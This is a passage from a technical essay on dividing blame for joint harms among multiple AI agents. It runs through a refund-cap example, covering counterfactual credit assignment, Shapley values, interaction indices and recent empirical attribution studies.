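In version two, no agent can keep the total within the cap if it controls only its own payment and the other payments stay as they are. By the time Billing acts, the customer already has $50. Joint harms therefore can't be dismissed as a distraction on the grounds that some agent could always have prevented them. Whether a designer could always have prevented them is a separate question.

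The claim is much more plausible about designers. Whoever set up the agents could have added a check on the total, or cut all three limits to $13. The lower limits would keep the total at $39 or less, but the agents would then have to refuse a $25 credit to a customer who had received nothing else.

However, someone who could have prevented a harm was not necessarily at fault for it. Whoever chose the cap could have prevented this one by setting it at $70, and the customer could have prevented it by complaining only once. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each rifle was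 equally likely to be loaded, each marksman has blame 1/10.

Suppose the designer of the first two agents believed there was a 5% chance that both would ever credit the same customer. If they did, the breach would depend on the missing check, so the designer's degree of blame is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. But the designer may have had good reason to know that Support routinely passes customers to Retention. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may ask what someone should have known, as with a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. By that standard, the designer's blame could be close to 1. The definition leaves out intentions and the alternatives that were available, so even this figure isn't a moral verdict.

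Naming a designer is right when one person or team controlled all the limits, had reason to expect that the payments would overlap, and could reasonably have added a check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that an agent is "sometimes the wrong causal unit", and that blaming the first or last agent to touch a failure can send engineers to repair a component that worked properly, when the fault lay in shared data or outdated permissions.

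Reruns can help show whether the design is at fault. *CARE* (2026) describes a way to improve customer-service agents already in use. It varies the model, instructions and tools separately where possible, and labels failures it can't isolate "multi-cause or unknown". If a different model follows the same instructions and still breaks the cap, but a payment tool that checks the total prevents the breach, the company has good evidence for changing the design and little reason to retrain Retention.

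The useful finding in that case would be that a particular team gave three agents separate payment limits with no check on the combined total. It identifies the designer, but people need its description of how the payments combine to know what to fix.

In other companies, attributing the breach to a designer raises the same problem among the designers. Suppose three departments each deployed an agent and chose a limit for it that was sensible on its own, while the finance department set the cap. In version one, either department could have prevented the breach by forbidding its agent to pay, so under the earliest-error rule, the blame would fall on whichever department had set its limit first. In version two, no department could have prevented the breach alone. The investigator would still have to explain how the departments' separate decisions produced the total.

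## Counterfactual credit assignment used as a measure of blame

Engineers who train teams of agents have a problem similar to the investigator's. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the probability of choosing each action) to make well-rewarded actions more likely. When several agents learn together, they often share one reward for the whole team. An agent that makes a good move while its teammates blunder gets a low reward, so it may learn to avoid the good move. The multi-agent credit-assignment problem is to work out how much each agent's action contributed to the shared reward.

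The standard solutions to credit assignment compare what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. They can be unreliable measures of blame, even though a harm can be treated as a negative reward. In the compensation cap example, the best-known solution assigns full blame to each of two agents for one breach and no blame to anyone for a larger one.

### The difference reward

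Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, studied networks in which agents route data packets. In one example, two routers share a link that costs x³ in total when it carries x packets, and each also has a private link that costs 2 per packet. A router that considers only its own packet picks the shared link, which would cost 1 if nobody else used it. When both routers do this, the total cost is 8. If one had used its private link, the total would have been 3.

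Wolpert and Tumer's solution was to reward each router for its effect on the total. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write this difference reward for agent *a* as

Dᵃ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u⁻ᵃ, cᵃ)).

- s is the state, and u lists the actions of all the agents.
- r(s, u) is the reward that the team actually received.
- u⁻ᵃ is the same list without agent *a*'s action, and cᵃ is a default action that takes its place, such as doing nothing.

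When both routers use the shared link, removing one router's packet would cut the total cost from 8 to 1, so that router's difference reward is −7. If it moves to its private link, the total cost is 3 with its packet and 1 without it, so its difference reward is −2. The router gains 5, the same amount by which the total cost falls. The second term of Dᵃ doesn't depend on what agent *a* does, so any change of action that raises Dᵃ raises the team's reward by the same amount. In simulations, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with ordinary shortest-path routing than with routing based on this idea.

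### The COMA advantage

The difference reward has two practical drawbacks. Someone has to choose the default action, and each agent needs its own simulation of what would have happened. Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA (short for counterfactual multi-agent), avoids both by comparing an agent's action with that agent's average behaviour. During training, a neural network called the critic learns to estimate Q(s, u), the total reward to expect from now on if the agents take the actions u in state s. The advantage of agent *a*'s action is

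Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ᵃ | τᵃ) Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′ᵃ)).

The sum runs over every action u′ᵃ that the agent could have taken, weighted by πᵃ(u′ᵃ | τᵃ), the probability that the agent would choose that action given τᵃ, its own history of observations and actions. The other agents' actions stay fixed. A positive advantage means that the agent's action was better for the team than its usual behaviour. In combat tests in the video game StarCraft, COMA performed significantly better on average than the other multi-agent methods of its type that Foerster and colleagues tried.

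### Both scores on the compensation cap

To turn these formulas into blame scores, let the harm be 1 if a customer's credits exceed $40 and 0 otherwise, and let the default action be paying nothing. For COMA, suppose each agent makes its payment with probability 0.6 and otherwise pays nothing.

| | Version one ($25 + $25) | Version two ($25 + $25 + $20) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference score of each agent | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
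| Sum of difference scores | 2 | 0 |
| COMA score of each agent | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Sum of COMA scores | 0.8 | 0 |

The difference score is similar to the decisive-error indicator, which makes the same comparison but with a corrected action as the default. In version one, where the breach needed both payments, the difference score counts the harm twice. In version two, where the breach didn't need any particular payment, it assigns no blame at all. Measuring the harm in dollars over the cap doesn't solve this, because the scores in version two would then be $25, $25 and $20, which add up to $70 of blame for a $30 overrun.

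COMA's score of 0.4 for Support depends on how often Support pays. Given that Retention paid, the customer's total would exceed the cap whenever Support paid, which happens 60% of the time, so Support's score is 1 − 0.6. If Support paid 95% of the time, its score would be only 0.05, and if it always paid, its score would be zero. This is perverse as a measure of blame, because the more reliably an agent adds to breaches, the less blame COMA assigns it for each one.

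Adding up COMA scores over a month of runs wouldn't show the company which agent contributed most to its breaches either, because any agent's average score is zero when the others' actions are fixed. When Retention pays and Support doesn't, Support scores 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, so its average when Retention pays is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

### Why a good learning signal need not divide blame

None of this is a problem for training, because an agent only needs to know which of its own options are better. When both routers used the shared link, their difference rewards added up to −14 although the total cost was 8, and both still had the right incentive to switch. Adding 100 to all of Support's scores would not change the behaviour it learns.

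The plain team reward gives every agent the right incentive, but Wolpert and Tumer argue in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* that an agent in a large team can hardly detect its own effect among everyone else's. Subtracting a second term from the reward removes much of this noise, and engineers can choose whichever term makes learning easiest. Wolpert and Tumer found that an average of all the agent's possible moves is often a good default, even though no agent could actually make such a move.

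An investigator assigning blame can't choose the default so freely. Suppose the default for Retention in version one were a routine credit of $20 instead of nothing. The customer would still have received $45, so Retention's score would fall from 1 to 0. Retention would learn the same behavior under either default, since not paying scores one point lower than paying in both cases. But whether the investigator blamed Retention at all would depend on the default.

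Developers now use similar comparisons to train language-model agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses them to discourage agents from free-riding on their partners, and *The Trace Is the State* (2026) runs each alternative action through to the team's final reward. The area is still small, with only six multi-agent papers among the 69 in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models. Teams that already compute such scores for training may well be tempted to read them as blame.

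### Scores designed for blame

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) start from the requirements that a method of assigning blame should satisfy. They define a team's inefficiency as the gap between its expected reward under the best possible policies and under its actual ones. One way to divide this gap among the agents is by marginal contribution, which is how much the team would gain if one agent alone switched to its best policy.

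In a simulation that tests this, four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower path. The team gains a point each time at least *m* agents choose the lower path and loses a point otherwise. All four always choose the upper path. When *m* is 1, any agent could have fixed the problem alone, so each is blamed for the whole gap and the total blame is four times too large. When *m* is 2, no agent could have fixed it alone, so each agent's blame is zero, although the team does just as badly. The two versions of the cap produce the same two errors.

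Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove that no method can have all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the agents' scores add up to the whole inefficiency.
- **Symmetry:** agents that contribute equally get equal scores.
- **Invariance:** an agent that makes no difference to any group's result gets zero.
- **Performance monotonicity:** an agent's blame doesn't rise when it adopts a policy that is at least as good for the team, while the others keep theirs.

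Marginal contribution lacks efficiency. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over all the coalitions it could join, lacks performance monotonicity. In a second simulation, one agent could override another's moves based on a model of how the other would behave. Under the Shapley value, the overriding agent's blame wasn't lowest when its model was correct, so it could have reduced its blame by acting on a false model and making the team perform worse.

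Their own method, average participation, satisfies only weaker forms of efficiency and performance monotonicity. For every possible group of agents, it calculates how much the group could have improved the result by changing together and divides that improvement equally among the members who can make a difference. It then averages over all the groups. In the cap example, Support and Retention get 0.5 each in version one, and each of the three agents gets 4/21, or about 0.19, in version two. The blame neither doubles nor disappears, but the scores in version two add up to only 0.57, which leaves 43% of the breach unassigned.

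All these scores require knowledge of how the agents would behave in other situations, which investigators can usually only estimate. When Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced errors into these estimates, scores based on the best guess typically overstated an agent's blame, and by more as the uncertainty grew. They propose giving each agent the lowest score consistent with the evidence. This protects agents from unfair blame but leaves more of the inefficiency unexplained.

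### When other agents respond

Holding the other agents' actions fixed can also be misleading when those agents were responding to the action being assessed. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin adds poison only after seeing the antidote go in, and the victim survives. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the antidote caused the survival, because the poison would have killed the victim without it. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, the researchers corrected for this problem and a related one. The maximum total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method used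 to calculate responsibility.

Later work measures how much of an action's effect passes through other agents. The main example in Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, is a simulated hospital where an AI recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician can override them. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C, the patient died, and treatment E would probably have saved the patient. E might be the better treatment, or it might only have led the clinician to act differently. To measure the second possibility, the method compares three scenarios:

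1. The AI recommends E, and the method records what the clinician would do from then on.
2. The AI recommends C, as it actually did.
3. The AI recommends C and keeps its actual later recommendations, but the clinician acts as in the first scenario.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third scenario and the second. The researchers examined alternative AI actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), close to 40% of these actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. As expected, the effect fell to zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. Much of the AI's apparent influence on the patient can therefore depend on the clinician's reactions.

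These effects can't simply be added together. Suppose that in version one, Retention pays $25 only if Support has already paid. If Support had refused, neither agent would have paid and there would have been no breach. There would also have been no breach if Support had refused and Retention had paid anyway, or if Support had paid and Retention had acted as though Support had refused. Support's own payment and Retention's reaction each account for the entire effect, so adding them counts it twice.

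*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that avoids this. It first measures the effect that passes through the agents' reactions, then counts only what the direct effect on the state adds to it. The total is correct, but in this example the formula assigns the whole effect to Retention's reaction. An equally valid formula could measure the direct effect first, and would assign the whole effect to Support's payment. An investigator can't determine from the total alone which order to use.

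The formula then uses the Shapley value to divide among the agents the part of the effect that passes through their reactions. Across 8,728 alternative actions from failed sepsis treatments, the sum of the separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from their combined effect by up to 95%, whereas the Shapley shares always summed to the combined effect. In one case, overriding the AI at a particular step would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. About 46% of that effect came from the clinician's and the AI's later actions, and the rest from the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's reactions should bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision.

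Counterfactual credit assignment should be applied to language-model agents with caution, because it could assign no blame to an orchestrator that only sends messages. In one experiment, a language model directed two simulated robots that delivered objects. When the researchers made one robot pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions in response. Its share of the effect was still zero, because it couldn't act on the environment directly.

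The calculations also assume that the possible actions and states can be ordered so that random factors always push in the same direction. In one of the 2023 tests, using the wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate, though the main sepsis results held under five other orders. It's hard to see what the right order would be for free-text messages.

### Resampling a step: Causal Agent Replay

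Shah's Causal Agent Replay, which assigned blame to Retention's step in version one, resamples each step of a language-model agent's run by having the same model decide again from that point. It does this many times and compares the failure rate with the original outcome. As in COMA, the alternative action comes from the agent's own policy, so nobody needs to supply a correct one.

Resampling one step also resamples every later one, which makes the results easy to misread. Suppose an agent greets a customer, decides whether to issue a refund, and then writes a confirmation. The refund decision is wrong 30% of the time, and no other step affects whether the run fails. After a failed run, resampling the decision prevents the failure 70% of the time. Resampling the greeting does too, because the agent then makes the refund decision again.

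This is why the method picks the latest step with a statistically detectable effect, which Shah calls the point-of-commitment rule. In this example, that step is the refund decision, because rewriting the confirmation changes nothing. In a simulated three-step run where only the middle step mattered, the rule correctly picked that step.

Another solution is to use the same random draws for the later steps in every rerun. Changing the greeting could then leave the refund decision as it was, and the greeting's measured effect would be zero. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses this technique to train language-model agents, but the technique requires tools whose results are predictable or stored in advance. Shah leaves it for future work because the draws are hard to match once two reruns contain different text.

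Shah tested a joint failure, which no single step can represent, by simulating a run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. A third step in the run has no effect. The figures imply that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time. After a failure, resampling from the first step reruns both, so the failure rate drops from 100% to 9%. Resampling from the second keeps the first step's error, so the rate drops only to 30%. The two effects are 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, although the steps' combined effect is only 0.91.

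Shah therefore also estimates Shapley values by keeping different subsets of steps as recorded and resampling the rest. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered, close to the correct share of 0.455 each, and about 0 for the third. Before rounding, they added up to 0.909, against an exact total of 0.91.

This success depends on the failure being partly random. If the agents always pay when their instructions allow it, the Shapley values are zero, and so are the single-step effects. So resampling can't reveal a fault in a design that the agents follow reliably.

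The tests were also entirely synthetic. Shah built the right answers into the simulations, so the tests are a sensible first check on the arithmetic but provide little evidence of accuracy on real traces. The method doesn't yet cover tools with real side effects, so a company would need a simulated payment system to replay a breach of the cap without crediting the customer again.

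## Shapley values and interaction indices for pairs of agents

Both Shah and Triantafyllou et al. used the Shapley value to avoid counting a joint effect twice or losing part of it. The resulting scores add up correctly, but they don't show whether the agents caused the harm separately or only together. An interaction index keeps that information by measuring how far the joint effect of two or more agents departs from the sum of their separate effects.

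### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players can divide what they produce together. A cooperative game has a set of *n* players and a function v that assigns a number v(T) to every coalition T. Here the players are agents, and v(T) is the harm that occurs when only the agents in T act as they did in the failed run. For the compensation cap, v(T) is 1 if the agents in T pay more than $40 in total, and 0 otherwise.

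To calculate the Shapley value, imagine that the agents join one at a time in a random order. Each agent's score is the average amount by which the harm rises when it joins:

φᵢ = Σ [t! (n − t − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)].

The sum runs over every coalition T that doesn't include agent *i*, and t is the number of agents in T. In version one, the harm rises from 0 to 1 when the second agent joins. Support joins second in half of the orders and Retention in the other half, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

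*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) lists four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies. Three match Triantafyllou and colleagues' efficiency, symmetry and invariance requirements. The fourth, linearity, means that if a company adds two measures of harm, each agent's score for the total is the sum of its scores for the two.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced these requirements. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists only three because its efficiency axiom already covers agents that make no difference.

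### Different systems with the same scores

The axioms determine how to divide the harm among individual agents, but very different systems can have the same division. Suppose two agents together cause a harm of 1 in each of these systems.

| System | Harm after removing either agent | Each agent's Shapley value | Pair index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent adds half the harm | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| The harm needs both agents | 0 | ½ | 1 |
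| Either agent is enough | 1 | ½ | −1 |

A company couldn't tell from the Shapley values alone whether removing one agent would halve the harm, end it or change nothing. The pair index in the last column distinguishes these cases. For two agents, it is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅). It is positive when the agents do more harm together than the sum of what they do alone, and negative when their effects overlap. Version one of the cap is the second system, so its pair index is 1.

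### Dividends and the Grabisch–Roubens index

With three or more agents, a pair's interaction can depend on who else is present. The Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, deals with this by giving every group of agents its own number. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, define the dividend of a coalition S as

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(s − t) v(T),

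where the sum runs over every coalition T contained in S, including S itself, and s and t are the sizes of the two coalitions. The dividend is the harm that a group adds beyond what its smaller groups already account for. Adding up the dividends of all the groups within a coalition gives back that coalition's harm, so the dividends lose no information.

In version one, Support and Retention each have an individual dividend of 0, and the pair has a dividend of 1. The Shapley value divides each group's dividend equally among its members, so the agents' values are the same whether the pair has a dividend of 1 or each agent has an individual dividend of ½.

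In version two, each of the three pairs has a dividend of 1, because any two payments exceed the cap but no single payment does. These dividends add up to 3, but the harm from all three agents is only 1, so the trio's dividend is −2. The negative dividend corrects for counting the same breach three times and doesn't mean that the third payment prevented any harm.

The number of dividends roughly doubles with each extra agent, so larger systems need a shorter summary. The best-known one averages a pair's interaction over all the coalitions that the other agents could form. According to Grabisch and colleagues, Murofushi and Soneda proposed this index for pairs, Grabisch extended it to larger groups, and Grabisch and Roubens identified the axioms behind it. Other papers often call it the Shapley interaction index. It begins with the interaction between agents *i* and *j* when the agents in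 T are already present:

δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The index is the weighted average

I(i, j) = Σ [t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · δᵢⱼ(T),

taken over every coalition T that contains neither *i* nor *j*. The weights give each coalition size the same total influence. For Support and Retention in version two, there are only two terms, each with a weight of ½:

- Without Billing, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because the breach needs both payments.
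- With Billing, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either payment is now enough.

The average is 0, and by symmetry it is also 0 for the other two pairs. Someone who used the index to test for interaction would conclude that the agents in version two don't interact, even though no agent can cause a breach alone.

### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues discuss the same three-player majority game and call the zeros "unexpected". Their alternative, the Shapley–Taylor index, requires choosing the largest group size to score. If that size is two, each agent's own score is the harm it causes when it acts alone. Each pair's score is the average of δᵢⱼ(T) over all orderings of the agents, where T is the set of agents that come before both i and j.

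In version two, each agent causes no harm alone and scores 0. Billing comes before both Support and Retention in one third of the orders, so the Support and Retention pair scores ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = ⅓. The other pairs also score ⅓. The scores add up to the whole breach and attribute all of it to pairs, which is a more sensible description than three zeros.

The Grabisch–Roubens indices don't add up in this way. In version one, the two Shapley values total 1 and the pair index is also 1, so the three numbers can't all be shares of the harm.

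### Which index to use

The Shapley–Taylor index also has a blind spot, as the three companies from the earlier comparison show, so it is not simply better.

| Each agent pays | Payments needed to exceed $40 | Shapley value per agent | Grabisch–Roubens per pair | Shapley–Taylor per agent | Shapley–Taylor per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | Three | ⅓ | ½ | 0 | ⅓ |
| $25 | Two | ⅓ | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |
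| $45 | One | ⅓ | −½ | 1 | −⅔ |

The Shapley–Taylor scores are identical in the first two companies, although the first can prevent a breach by refusing one payment and the second has to refuse two. The scores match because the method has to allocate the effects of larger groups and divides them among the pairs. In the first company, the pair scores are shares of a harm that needs all three agents. The Grabisch–Roubens index distinguishes the companies, as long as the reader understands that a score of 0 can result from opposite interactions cancelling out.

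Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object to both indices. Once pairs get scores, the four Shapley axioms no longer determine a unique answer, so each index needs a further axiom, which they consider less natural than the original four. They instead choose the scores for agents and pairs that most closely reproduce the harm of every coalition while satisfying the four axioms. This principle is attractive, but it doesn't help with version two, where the best fit gives each agent ⅓ and each pair 0 and so predicts a harm of ⅓ from a single payment that causes none.

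For a system of three or four agents, the sensible choice is to report all the dividends, or just the harm for each coalition. A larger system needs a summary, and the Grabisch–Roubens index is a reasonable one if the investigator also reports the highest and lowest interactions it averages. The Shapley–Taylor index is more suitable when the scores must add up to the total harm, for example if a company wants to divide the cost of a breach among pairs of departments.

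The measure of harm can matter as much as the index. If v(T) is the number of dollars over the cap, the Grabisch–Roubens index in version two is 15 for Support and Retention and 10 for each of the other pairs. Nothing cancels out, because the third payment makes the breach larger. The Shapley–Taylor scores are about 13.3, 8.3 and 8.3, which sum to the full $30. A yes-or-no measure is appropriate if all breaches are equally serious, but it hides these differences.

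### Harm that depends on connections

All these calculations assume that any group of agents can combine. This assumption holds for the cap, because payments add up whether or not the agents have exchanged messages. In other systems, agents can cause a joint harm only if they are connected.

Suppose a customer in version two can reach another agent only through a handoff. Support and Retention hand customers to each other, and so do Retention and Billing, but Support and Billing do not. Without Retention, the customer could not leave the first agent, and the total would stay within the cap.

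The Myerson value, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1977, accounts for such restrictions. It splits each coalition into the groups that its links connect, adds up the harm each group could cause on its own, and then calculates the Shapley value as usual. In this example, Support and Billing no longer cause a breach as a pair. Retention's score rises from ⅓ to ⅔, and the other two agents get ⅙ each.

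The position value treats the links as the players. All the agents are present from the start, and the links join in a random order. Each link's worth is the average rise in harm when it joins, and the method divides that worth equally between the two agents at its ends. Here either link alone is enough for a breach, so each is worth ½, which gives Retention ½ and the other agents ¼ each.

The worth of the links is more useful than the agents' final scores for finding a faulty handoff, because it attributes the harm to a connection that a developer can change. But like any other Shapley value, it can be the same whether a breach needs both links or only one. If each agent paid $15, a breach would need both links, and each would again be worth ½. The company could then prevent the breach by closing one handoff, whereas in the original example it has to close both. The pair index for the two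 links distinguishes these cases, since it is 1 when the breach needs both and −1 when either is enough.

Both values depend on an accurate list of the connections. An investigator who applied them to the ordinary cap and counted only messages as connections could wrongly conclude that two agents who never communicate can't cause a breach together, even though their payments draw on the same $40.

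### What it means to remove an agent

To calculate v(T), an investigator has to choose a default to replace the behavior of the agents outside T. The usual options are silence, an action that experts consider safe, a new decision from the same agent, and a substitute such as a different model. The default affects the result of removing one agent at a time, as noted earlier, and can also reverse the sign of an interaction.

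In version one, suppose the investigator replaces Support, Retention or both. For resampling, assume that each agent pays $25 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise.

| What replaces a removed agent | Breach with both replaced | Breach with one replaced | Breach with neither replaced | Shapley value per agent | Pair index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, so no payment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
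| A safe credit of $15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A substitute that pays $20 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A new decision by the same agent | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Each of these answers is correct for a different question. An index of 1 is correct if the company is thinking of stopping one agent from paying, since that would be enough. An index of −1 is correct if it plans to switch to agents that pay $20, because it would have to replace both. The numbers for resampling are small only because the agents would probably have made the same decisions again.

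Silencing an agent is the simplest way to remove it, but this can cause unrelated problems, such as a later agent waiting for a message that never arrives. For example, *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested a language-model agent with different parts of its prompt removed. The part that described the search tools also contained the command for submitting an answer, so its high Shapley value partly reflects the agent's inability to submit answers properly without it.

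Removing one agent at a time also underrates agents that duplicate each other's work, as in version two. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, note this problem and also tried corrupting an agent's output with false statements. Unlike removal, corruption can mislead the other agents as well as deprive them of useful information. It is probably the better test for a security team worried about a compromised agent.

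### The cost of testing every coalition

Testing every coalition of *n* agents takes 2ⁿ runs, which is more than a million for twenty agents. If the outcomes are partly random, the investigator has to repeat each run. The number of runs grows much faster when the players are individual actions, since one agent may act dozens of times.

When there are too many coalitions to calculate exact values, the usual remedy is to sample some of the coalitions or joining orders and average the results. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this for Shapley values in simulations with four agents and five time steps. Each simulation had 20 actions, few enough to calculate the exact values. They compared the estimates with the exact values using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are in exactly the same proportions.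 With ten samples, the similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the simulation and the model. With 1,000 samples, it was above 0.99 in every case.

The main experiments also used 1,000 samples, but a typical run of the simulated economy had about 338 actions. The number of evaluations grows with the number of samples times the number of actions, so a run that long needs roughly 338,000. The test on 20 actions doesn't establish that the estimates were equally accurate for these longer runs.

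Sampling also works for interactions, and *SHAP-IQ* (2023) gives a single method for approximating Shapley interaction indices of any order. However, there are many more numbers to estimate. Ten agents have 45 pairs, which is manageable, but 338 actions have 56,953. Estimates are also noisier when positive and negative interactions cancel out. In version two, each sampled interaction is either 1 or −1, so an average of 100 samples would typically miss the true value of 0 by about 0.1.

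### Studies that score individuals

Most recent work on systems of language-model agents computes only individual scores. Tang and colleagues simulated an economy and a financial market with ten agents each, and a social network with twenty. They studied runs in which a measure of risk, such as the unpredictability of inflation or the spread of opinions, exceeded a threshold. Each action's Shapley value was its share of the final risk. To remove an action, they replaced it with one that experts had marked as safe and reran the simulation with the remaining actions fixed. The agents therefore couldn't react to the change, which excludes the kind of indirect effect that mattered in the sepsis simulations.

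Replacing the ten actions with the highest scores reduced the risk in the market by 51% to 78%, depending on the model. When a language model picked the actions by reading the log, using a method based on Zhang and colleagues' work, the change in risk ranged from a 5% reduction to a 9% increase. This is good evidence that reruns provide information that a log-reader misses. But the test used the same safe replacements as the Shapley calculation, which gave the Shapley method an advantage.

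One result from the economy suggests that the interactions matter. When the agents ran on Qwen-Plus, replacing the three highest-scoring actions increased the risk by 32%. Replacing three random actions increased it by 86%, so the scores were still useful, but an action that raises risk on average can evidently have a different effect in the actual run. Individual scores can't show which other actions caused the difference.

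Tang and colleagues also conclude that agents tend to raise or lower risk at the same time. At each step, their measure divides the size of the agents' total score by the size it would have if all the scores had the same sign, so it is 1 when all the agents push risk in the same direction. This measures agreement between individual scores, which can occur without interaction. In the market, the measure averaged between 0.25 and 0.35. Ten agents with scores of equal size and random signs would average about 0.25, so the evidence for coordination there is weak. The evidence is stronger in the social network, where the measure averaged between 0.42 and 0.73 and the same random baseline is about 0.18.

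A much larger study shows how individual scores can depend on which agents an investigator includes. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) covers 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky over 14 days in April 2026. These were ordinary users, not simulated agents, but the paper proposes the same method for simulations. It uses the Aumann–Shapley value, which gradually increases every player's participation at once instead of adding players one at a time. Each user's score depends on how quickly the total changes with that user's data during this increase. The calculation takes less than ten milliseconds and needs no reruns, but it requires a smooth formula for the outcome. A cap that is either broken or not would need a smooth approximation.

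For one topic, the researchers measured overall activity with a formula that combined users' followers, posts and replies. The tenth of users with the most followers accounted for 24% of the total. This share doubled to 48% when the researchers drew panels of 100 people from the most visible 5% of users. Random panels of 100 understated the share of the top 1% of users, which averaged 0.8%, compared with 3.7% in the full data. The researchers don't claim that users with high scores caused the activity, and they report no scores for pairs.

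Jiang and colleagues come closer to measuring interactions, and their method needs only a single run. A language model traces each point that earned marks in the final answer back to the earlier statements it relied on. The method then finds the smallest sets of agents whose statements were enough to support that point, calculates each set's dividend, and divides it equally among the members. In one of their examples, agent B finds a piece of evidence and agent E turns it into the answer, so the dividend belongs to the pair and each agent gets half. The published results contain only the agents' final scores, although the calculation includes the dividends of sets of agents.

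They tested the method on 50 medical questions, each answered by three agents. Its rankings of the agents agreed fairly well with those from exact Shapley values, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.58 for removing one agent at a time. It needed about 14 model calls per question instead of 96. But the agents worked on separate parts of each question and their contributions didn't interact, so the test doesn't show whether the method can find interactions. The method also had a recurring problem of missing that either of two agents' contributions would have been enough, which is worrying because that is the difference between a pair index of 1 and one of −1.

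A second experiment covered four more complicated workflows, with 50 cases each. The agents' scores had an average correlation of 0.87 with the damage from moderate or severe corruption of their output, and 0.81 with the damage from removing them. However, some agents that contributed little to the answer could still make the whole system fail when corrupted, because of their position in the workflow. An agent's score for contributing to a good answer is therefore not necessarily a good measure of the harm it can do.

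### Interactions measured over all 32 combinations

Liu measured interactions between five parts of a single agent's prompt: instructions for planning, using tools, keeping a memory, structuring its reasoning and reflecting on its progress. Liu tested all 32 combinations of these parts with the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Answers scored between 0 and 1 according to how closely their words matched the correct answer.

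The agent scored 0.284 with only the tool instructions and 0.210 with all five parts. Over ten repetitions, the averages were 0.233 and 0.177. Adding either structured reasoning or reflection to the tool instructions lowered the score by about 0.07, but adding both lowered it by only 0.013. The dividend for these three parts together was 0.175, the largest interaction Liu found. Liu presents it as an exploratory finding because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352 and the same dividend was close to zero on a set of mathematics problems.

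Liu doesn't report Grabisch–Roubens indices, but the published scores are enough to calculate them. For structured reasoning and reflection, the index is only about 0.02, but this is an average, and the two parts help each other mainly when the agent can use tools. The interaction is positive in all four settings with the tool instructions, reaching 0.15, but ranges from −0.05 to 0.01 without them. The pattern is similar to the one in version two of the cap.

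These numbers are also noisy. With only the tool instructions, the interaction between structured reasoning and reflection is 0.126 in the single run but 0.045 when calculated from the ten-run averages. An interaction combines four measured scores and accumulates the errors in all of them, so a study of pairs generally needs more repetitions than a study of individuals.

Liu also compared two models that predict a combination's score from its parts. The simpler model, which adds the parts' separate effects, explained 87% of the variation in held-out combinations. Adding a term for each pair reduced this to 75%. Liu concludes that the interference is mostly additive. This fairly describes the average pattern, but the larger model had 16 parameters to estimate from 32 scores, so it could easily perform worse even if some interactions were real.

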